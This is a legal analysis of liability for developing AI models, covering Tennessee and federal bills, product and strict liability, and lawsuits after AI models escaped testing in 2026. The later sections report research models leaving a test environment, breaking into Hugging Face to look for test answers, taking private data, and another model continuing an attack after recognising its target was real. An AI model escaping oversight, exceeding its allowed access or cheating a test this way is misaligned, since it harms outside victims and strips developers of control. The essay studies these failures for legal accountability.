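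The definition of training made the bill even broader, because it included developing a large language model that the developer knows someone will use to teach another AI system. A company that sold a general model to a maker of companion apps might have had to ask whether it had helped to train the companion. Other parts were too vague for a criminal law. Whether someone "would feel" able to form a friendship with a program depends on the person, and a developer facing 15 years in prison needs to know in advance whether a design is legal. Free-speech challenges would also have been likely, since the bill punished developers for the kind of conversation their systems could hold.

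Legislators did not pass the felony provision. They amended the bill on April 23, 2026, and the governor signed it on May 22, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1493*. As enacted, it only requires a state advisory commission to study AI and report by January 31, 2027. The House passed the amended bill 88 to 0, but we can't infer from that vote how many members would have supported the original.

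### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far broader federal bill on September 3, 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which usually means AI that is much more capable than people at almost everything. An individual who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority.

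The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as bypassing a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A hidden copy could survive, so destruction would work best if the department had monitored the model since training began.

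The hardest part of the ban is its definition of superintelligence. In the September 3 summary, the term included any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That wording might have covered models already on sale. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report on the bill that the sponsors unveiled on September 23, gives the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". This is narrower, but it does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or in how many fields the system must surpass human ability. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the sponsors fear but very hard to test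 for.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The weapons criterion covers a definite danger, but the capacity to deceive could describe almost any capable language model, since such a model can write a convincing lie when asked. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably expects the detailed rules to be narrower.

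Under a ban defined by capability, the developer of a general model could commit the crime before tests revealed what the model could do. The British offence avoids this problem because a person who fine-tunes a model on abuse images knows his purpose before he starts. The sponsors would have companies submit plans to the department before development, so that officials could stop a risky project early. That helps only if someone can predict the new model's abilities from the plan. If the prediction is wrong, a conviction could depend on whether prosecutors had to prove that the developer knew it was building a prohibited model, and the sponsors' summary does not mention any requirement of knowledge or intent.

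Sanders's main argument is that companies which admit they may lose control of their systems should not be free to build stronger ones. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that his announcement referred to the OpenAI escape of July 2026, which happened during a safety exercise, before any release. Casar objects to letting companies decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. Some employees of AI companies agree with the sponsors. Cappelletti quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz, who thinks the present course will most likely end in catastrophe for humanity.

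The main political objection is that other countries would carry on. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Roll Call reports that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic ban would apply even without them. The objection is strong if the main danger is that a rival state will use superintelligence against the United States, because stopping alone would then be dangerous. It is weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control such a system, since Americans would be no safer if an American laboratory built it first. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting the problem but called for "a more measured approach".

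The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it, and Congress has not passed it. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass because Republicans control Congress and lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

### Why the British offence could pass

| | UK section 72 | UK section 99 | Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
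| Forbidden act | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Training AI to do any of eight things | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or a system with its "precursors" |
| Mental element | For making, probably the purpose; for possession and supply, ignorance is a defence | None personal to the maker: a reasonable person's view of what the tool is for | Knowledge | None in the sponsors' summary |
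| Other defences | Preventing crime; authorised testing | All reasonable steps against misuse; preventing crime | None | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 3 years | 60 years | 20 years |
| Is release necessary? | No | No | No | No |
| Status | Enacted, but not in force in late August 2026 | In force | Replaced by a study | Proposed |

None of the four measures requires release, so reluctance to punish unreleased work cannot explain why only the British offences became law. Section 72 was easier to pass because its target is narrow. Parliament had already banned the images, and a model built to produce them has no lawful use outside testing and police work. Congress reasoned similarly when it found no legitimate private reason to hold smallpox. Ministers could also tell AI companies that the offence would place no burden on them. Tennessee's sponsors, by contrast,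 proposed to ban features that millions of people want, and Sanders and Casar want to stop a line of research that its supporters expect to cure diseases.

Even an offence this narrow might face a constitutional challenge in the United States. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes an October 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person. Judge John Z. Lee, who wrote the ruling, invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents behind it. Defence lawyers will argue that a person who may keep such images at home may also keep the program that made them. That argument would fail for models that reproduce real victims, because the ruling does not protect images of real people.

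Section 99 is the more useful precedent for AI with lawful uses. Parliament criminalised making a tool that some people could use innocently, but it did not criminalise possessing one, and it gave careful makers a defence.

### Model M under the three texts

Neither British section applies to Model M, because its danger lies in biology. If Parliament rewrote section 72 to cover pathogens, the company would probably still be innocent, because it did not make the model for that use. Its test results would not change this, since discovering what a model can do does not change what it was made for. The testing itself might cause more legal trouble. The testers might fine-tune a copy on data about viruses to see how dangerous a thief could make Model M, and that copy would look very much like something adapted for making pathogens. The company would need an exemption for this testing.

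Under a version of section 99, the charge should fail at the start, because a reasonable person would hardly think that the company built a general model for making pathogens. If a court disagreed, the outcome would depend on how well the company guards the weights. The company would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse, and refusing to pay for better security would count heavily against it.

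Under Tennessee's original bill, the company would have committed a Class A felony, and could have faced 15 years or more in prison, if it had trained Model M in Tennessee after July 1, 2026 to chat in a warm and human way, as developers commonly do. This would have been a crime even though no member of the public had used the model. The bill would not have punished the company for the model's dangerous capabilities, because it did not mention weapons and the company did not knowingly train the model to support killing.

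Only the federal bill targets what makes Model M dangerous. A model that can seriously help someone make a pathogen very likely has the biological precursor, even if it is far from superintelligent, and keeping it on a guarded server would not exempt it from the ban. The company would have had to disclose its suspicions in a plan before training. Once the tests confirmed them, the department would probably supervise the removal of the biological skill, which may be impossible without damaging the rest of the model. It is harder to say whether anyone should go to prison, because the company only suspected the danger when it trained Model M. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the company hid the test results and kept the weights.

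## Why product liability looks at design but waits for sale and injury

Few legislatures have made it a crime to build an AI model, so a developer is more likely to face a civil claim. Under product liability law, people injured by a defective product can sue the company that made or sold it. The court may find fault with a design decision the company made years earlier. But nobody can sue until the product has hurt someone, and usually the company must also have supplied it.

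### How American courts judge a design

Each American state has its own injury law, but many courts draw on the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute summarises judge-made law. Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous defective products even if they had taken all possible care. Section 1 of the 1998 Restatement on product liability makes businesses liable for harm caused by defects in products they sell or otherwise distribute. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

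Suppose a company sells 100,000 electric heaters that stay on when they fall over. A cut-off switch would add $2 to the cost of each one. Without it, the company should expect ten fires, each causing $50,000 of injury and damage, and the switch would prevent eight of them.

Cost of the safer design: 100,000 × $2 = $200,000

Expected injury and damage avoided: 8 × $50,000 = $400,000

The switch would save twice what it costs, so a jury could well find the heater defective. At $5 a switch, the cost would rise to $500,000 and the original design would probably pass. The cost also includes any loss of usefulness, for example if the new heater turned off whenever a pet bumped it. Courts in some states ask instead, or as well, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

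The company decided to omit the switch before it sold any heaters. But if it had left all 100,000 in a warehouse, nobody could have brought a product claim about the design. Judges developed these rules to compensate injured people, and they made sellers pay partly because a seller can spread the cost over its prices. But waiting for an injury could make jurors overestimate how dangerous the design looked beforehand, because of the hindsight effect that Kneer and Machery measured.

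Training choices are design choices too. If a chatbot helped a customer poison someone, the victim's lawyers could argue that the developer should have left certain chemistry texts out of the training data. They would first have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app made by Character Technologies to proceed.

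### Europe's new directive

The European Union settled that question in *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), a directive that replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may reasonably expect or than the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove that a better design existed. A maker that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm, unless it proves that even the most advanced knowledge could not have revealed the defect.

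The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. National governments must write it into their own law, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week announced that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules cover apps and AI systems from December 9, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

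Austria was late in preparing its law. Consultation on the draft ended on November 12, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If Austria misses the deadline, people there will not be able to invoke the directive directly against a private company. Austrian judges would have to interpret the existing statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows, and a victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

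### Does internal use count?

Under the directive, a maker is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means the first supply in the Union, whether paid or free. Putting into service means the first use in the Union in the course of business, if nobody has supplied the product before then.

Suppose a developer in Paris uses its unreleased model to write and run the company's code, and the model gets onto the internet and destroys thousands of people's private files. The directive's wording favours the victims, because it counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. There would be little point in that if using one's own product could never lead to liability. The company could still argue that the directive's examples of products put into service are lifts, machinery and medical devices,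 which are very different from a research tool.

A developer that only tests its model has a better defence, because testing a product, such as a lift, comes before putting it into service. A developer that uses its model only in California also has a better defence, even if the model harms French people, because putting a product into service requires a first use in the European Union. No court has yet ruled on either point.

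The directive also compensates only individuals, and it excludes data they use for work and property they use only for work, so a company could not use it to claim for a hacked database. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies, but those fines do not compensate victims.

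Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy. Uuk said that several members of the parliament see gaps in how the law covers company experiments that harm people or businesses. An act like van Sparrentak's could close some of these gaps by making liability begin before a product goes into service, but someone would still need to have been harmed.

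### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would create a federal right to sue over AI products. Its definition of design includes choosing the training data, training and fine-tuning the system, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that result.

The 1998 Restatement applies to companies in the business of selling or distributing products. The bill would also cover a "developer" that designs, produces or owns an AI system for its own use. But to prove a defective design, a victim would ordinarily have to show that a reasonable alternative existed "at the time of sale or distribution". If a company uses its own model and never supplies it to others, there is no sale or distribution, so a court would struggle to apply the test. The victim might do better under an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design,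 which requires no proof of an alternative.

| | 1998 US Restatement | EU directive | AI LEAD Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a design defective? | A reasonable alternative would have made it safer, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | It is less safe than the public may expect or the law requires | Much as in the Restatement, with an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs |
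| Must the maker supply the product? | Yes | No, if it puts the product into service itself | The definition of developer does not require it, but the main design test assumes it |
| Must someone have suffered harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. The wtfvote.us tracker page *AI LEAD Act* showed no later action in June 2026, and at the end of August PolicyRisk's tracker page, also titled *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

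### The threat of a lawsuit can change the design

Durbin expects the bill to change how companies behave before anyone gets hurt. He predicted in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, that it would force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* likewise describes liability as a direct financial reason to look for risks before release. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that even negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

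Product liability can affect training well before a sale. A developer that plans to sell its next model might see a 2% chance that one dangerous skill will lead to $3 billion in claims, which is an expected liability of $60 million. If it can train the model without that skill for $20 million, it has a good reason to do so, even though no one has been injured and no court is involved.

Product liability has much less effect on a developer that never intends to supply its model to anyone, or that finds a dangerous capability after training and decides to keep the model to itself. In the second case, fear of product claims may have helped prevent a release, which is a real benefit. But once the developer has decided against release, those claims give it little reason to delete the weights or guard them better. The pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere, such as negligence law.

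### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that would kill five million people, and a court would award $10 million for each death. The damages would come to $50 trillion, far more than any company is worth. The expected harm is

0.0001 × $50 trillion = $5 billion.

A developer with $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million. A company that cares only about money would not buy it.

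Van der Merwe and colleagues draw the same conclusion about damages that exceed what a company is worth. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for a catastrophe because an enormous award seems unfair. If they had to choose between regulation and lawsuits, they would choose regulation, because a regulator can require the safeguard regardless of how much the developer could pay in damages.

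The 1985 European rules let governments cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. The new directive forbids caps, but victims still can't collect more than the company has. The directive also lets governments set up compensation schemes for the victims of insolvent makers, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would encourage safer design only if riskier developers paid more into it. Under the AI LEAD Act, victims of an insolvent developer could sue the business that used its system, but that business may well be poorer than the developer was.

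To restore some of the missing pressure on developers, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest injury that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so a developer could lose a great deal while it still had the money to pay. However, the proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation.

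### Model M, kept and then released

Nobody can yet bring a product claim over Model M, because it has hurt no one and the company has not supplied it. The AI LEAD Act would probably classify the company as a developer, but would not give anyone a claim without harm. If thieves copied the model and used it to kill people, the company would have a strong defence under the European directive, whose preamble exempts makers if someone else took the product out of the manufacturing process against their will. The victims' families would have to sue for negligence instead.

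Now suppose the company sells access to Model M, and a customer uses it to make a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. At the time of release, the chance of such an attack was 1 in 100. If a court values each death at $10 million, the expected harm was 0.01 × 10,000 × $10 million, or $1 billion. Training a version without the dangerous skill would have cost $100 million, counting the loss of some useful abilities, and would have removed 80% of the risk. That would have avoided $800 million in expected harm, eight times the cost. If an American court treated the model as a product, the victims' families could make a strong case that its design was defective. If the company had never released the model, the same training would have given nobody a claim.

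The company would blame the murderer. American courts increasingly accept that defence only if the maker could not have foreseen the misuse, and the company could have foreseen it from Model M's test results. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, and they might do the same for an AI developer. In Europe, the company could argue that a product's safety depends on reasonably foreseeable use, and that the directive's examples of foreseeable misuse involve inattentive workers and children, not terrorists. The families could answer that judges must consider all the circumstances, and that a third party's act does not reduce a maker's liability for a defective product. The company also could not claim that nobody could have discovered the danger, because the tests had revealed it.

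If the families won, the damages for 10,000 deaths would come to $100 billion. A company worth $20 billion could pay at most a fifth of that.

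## Liability for dangerous activities, and the models that escaped from testing in 2026

A developer that never supplies its model to anyone faces little risk of product liability. But judges long ago developed other rules for people who keep dangerous things or do dangerous work, and those rules do not require a sale. After OpenAI's models escaped from testing in July 2026, several plaintiffs asked American courts to control how AI companies train and test their models.

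### Liability for dangerous things that escape

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water ran through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay. As Mr Justice Blackburn had said in the court below, someone who collects on his land anything likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

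English courts have applied the escape requirement literally. When a shell exploded inside a munitions factory in 1942 and injured an inspector, Norah Read, the House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing dangerous had left the premises. Later judges limited the rule to extraordinary uses of land and to damage of a foreseeable kind, and ruled out claims for personal injury. The owner also has a defence if a stranger let the thing out and the owner could not have guarded against it. Australia's highest court abandoned the rule in 1994 and left such cases to the law of negligence.

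Most American states have a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under section 20 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Those who carry out the activity are strictly liable for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Nothing has to leave anyone's land, but someone must have been injured or had property damaged.

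Strict liability can extend to damage caused by criminals. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage, Alaska, and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held the company that kept the explosives strictly liable, because it did not consider it extraordinary for thieves to destroy evidence. An English court applying *Rylands* might well have excused the company.

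Negligence requires carelessness as well as damage, but it can make a custodian liable for what escapees choose to do. In 1962, boys from a young offenders' institution were on a training exercise on an island in Poole Harbour. They escaped at night while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held in 1970 that the Home Office could be liable, because the supervisors should have expected carelessness to lead to such damage.

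### Stopping a danger before it hurts anyone

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community, and danger alone may be enough. In 1857 English judges upheld the conviction of two men, Lister and Biggs, for keeping so much flammable naphtha in a London warehouse that it endangered the neighbourhood, even though it had not caught fire. Public nuisance therefore gives the neighbours of the man with petrol in his cellar a better chance of acting before a fire than the other doctrines do.

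A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, to prevent harm that has not yet happened. The plaintiff has to show that serious harm is likely and, usually, imminent. In 1885 an English judge refused to stop a company from heaping chemical waste beside a river, although a paper maker downstream feared that it would ruin his water. The judge refused because the danger was not imminent and the company might still find a way to keep the waste out of the river.

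The Illinois Supreme Court went further in 1981, when it ordered a company to close a toxic-waste landfill above an old coal mine and dig up the waste because the chemicals would very probably escape. In a separate opinion, Justice Howard Ryan argued that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. His reasoning, which also underlies the calculation of expected deaths for a stored model, would help anyone trying to stop a project with a small chance of killing thousands.

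However, judges are reluctant to act on a remote risk of catastrophe. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which they feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because a speculative fear of future harm gave them no right to sue. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers similarly cautious about whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

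### Is training an abnormally dangerous activity?

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI like blasting or keeping a tiger. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. If a driver runs someone over, a court asks whether she was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would examine a developer's precautions but probably not the decision to train the model at all. Weil argues that a developer could follow the best current practice and still impose a large risk on others, because nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI reliably safe.

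Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and a training run still carries $300 million of expected harm to other people. The developer expects to earn $200 million from the run. It would go ahead under negligence law, because it would owe nothing for that harm, but strict liability would leave it with an expected loss of $100 million, so it would cancel.

Cancelling would be the right decision if nobody else gained from the model. But if the public would also receive $500 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as scientific discoveries, cancelling would cost society $400 million overall. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a court deciding what care was reasonable can take those wider benefits into account.

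Of Section 20's other requirements, the easiest to meet is probably that the activity be uncommon, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, even though huge numbers of people use AI. The requirement of physical harm is harder to meet. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports strict liability but concedes that courts have built the doctrine around injuries and property damage, whereas AI hacking mostly causes financial loss and data theft. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine to AI hacking, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm.

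Whether strict liability applies can also depend on whether ordinary care would have prevented the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable for a leak from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, and that negligence law could deal with anyone who had failed to take it. A developer could make the same argument about a model that escaped from a badly built test environment. Weil's argument is stronger for a model that could get past every safeguard its developer can reasonably be expected to build.

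Ramakrishnan would instead fill some of the gaps in negligence law. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or deliberate wrong, a victim should be able to take the case to a jury without proving which precaution the developer neglected. Courts should also allow some claims for purely economic or emotional injury in such cases. These changes would help a company whose systems an AI had hacked. But developers who fear lawsuits would still have a reason not to look for dangers or report them, which Ramakrishnan sees as a problem with lawsuits generally.

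### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in May and June, the company began training several research models it did not intend to release. Some of them reached the internet without permission during training. An internal team noticed a case in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed.

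OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than it applies to released models. Many copies of one research model left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They took a limited amount of private data, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied private test data. Most of the copies already had the answers they needed, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

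Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21. It said that its monitoring had raised an alarm on July 19 and that it then notified Hugging Face. California alleges instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which would suggest that OpenAI's monitoring was worse than its account implies. OpenAI has since quarantined the research model's weights.

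The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had entered the systems of three organisations since April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic did not intend to release that model generally. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

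Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models' values. It listed simple checks that could have prevented them, such as testing the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw, which is harder to guard against, but the company had missed a warning weeks earlier. Both cases look more like carelessness than like dangers nobody could have contained, so they support a negligence claim better than they support Weil's argument for strict liability.

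Anthropic also noted that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. Testers had left those safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. A model can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders during testing than after release, at least if customers cannot access the weights.

### Why hacking law is hard to apply

A person who did what these models did would probably have committed a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. But a court cannot convict a model, and the companies' staff did not intend their models to enter anyone else's systems.

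In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a prosecutor could plausibly use a clause on recklessly causing damage against a company that disabled safeguards on a powerful hacking model and left it a route to the outside world. However, the clause requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, even if the damage was only reckless.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove this difficulty. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread much further than he expected, but Morris had written it to enter other people's computers. In 2021 a judge allowed a claim against Porsche over a software update that had unintended effects on a car, but Porsche had sent the update deliberately. OpenAI, by contrast, had meant to keep its models away from Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues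 acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

British prosecutors would face a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and suggests that the law may not cover a developer who was only reckless or negligent. Parliament could close that gap with an offence like the one in the Science Museum case, which punishes an organisation for exposing the public to a risk.

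### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

On September 29 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's anti-hacking law and wants a court order barring unauthorised access by the company or its AI. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

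California's anti-hacking law requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness usually means believing that something is very likely true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. OpenAI failed to pass on a warning, which is closer to carelessness. LASST's better evidence may be that OpenAI removed safeguards and set its models tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI has confirmed that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the break-in.

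LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. Under this section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section covers developers whether or not they have released anything.

But the section removes only one excuse. The plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, including any knowledge the law requires, and the defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. OpenAI could therefore not defend itself by saying that its models acted on their own, but it could still argue that nobody at the company knew they would leave the test environment.

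Hugging Face would have been a more natural plaintiff than LASST, but it is not a party. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). LASST says it is entitled to sue because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss as grounds for a doctors' association to sue, as long as the spending served the association's existing mission and was not just the cost of suing.

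LASST's suit does not seek damages, so it cannot test Weil's proposal for punitive damages after a near miss. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", the term Weil uses. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 such incidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. With ten incidents for each catastrophe, the damages would probably be too small to make developers prevent the worst harms. The proposal also depends on victims being willing to sue, and Hugging Face has not sued.

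### California's suit and the attempts to stop development

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading people about how safely it tested them. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its models more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information about the incidents.

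Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other developers have the same problem, that may be a good argument for a law covering all of them, but it is a weak defence to a nuisance claim, since a factory is not allowed to poison a river just because other factories do.

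Public nuisance law may suit an unreleased model better than a released one. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer does not control its products after selling them. OpenAI controlled its test environment and could have shut it down. Bonta would still have to show that the danger to the public was substantial, and that running the tests this way was unreasonable despite their value for safety.

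On November 12 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want the court to prohibit both developing and deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on past escapes and on company leaders' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". The non-profits, too, claim that they had to divert resources from other work.

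Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry. Eight other states have asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models share human values.

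These cases are at an early stage. Florida's motion was still pending on November 13. On the same day, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no court had ruled on the non-profits' claims and no defendant had filed a response. California's case is even newer. The court does not appear to have ruled in LASST's case.

### What if nothing had escaped?

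If its models had stayed in the test environment, OpenAI would have avoided most of its legal exposure, even though the models would have had the same skills and tendency to cheat, and the company would have missed the same warnings.

| Claim | What the plaintiff or prosecutor must show | What would be left without an escape |
|---|---|---|
| *Rylands v Fletcher* | A dangerous thing escaped and damaged someone's property | Nothing |
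| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity caused physical harm | Nothing |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused harm | Nothing |
| Federal hacking law | Someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Nothing |
| LASST's suit | Unlawful or unfair conduct cost LASST money or property | Almost nothing |
| California: misleading the public | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people | The claim, with much weaker evidence |
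| California: public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public | A claim that the testing was dangerous |
| The non-profits' suit | Unlawful or unfair conduct cost the plaintiffs money or property | Most of the argument about future danger |

California's claim about misleading statements depends least on an escape. If a company promises constant oversight of its tests and doesn't provide it, the promise is false from the start. Without an escape, though, Bonta's office might never have learned how OpenAI ran its tests, and the company could have cited its clean record as evidence that its safeguards worked.

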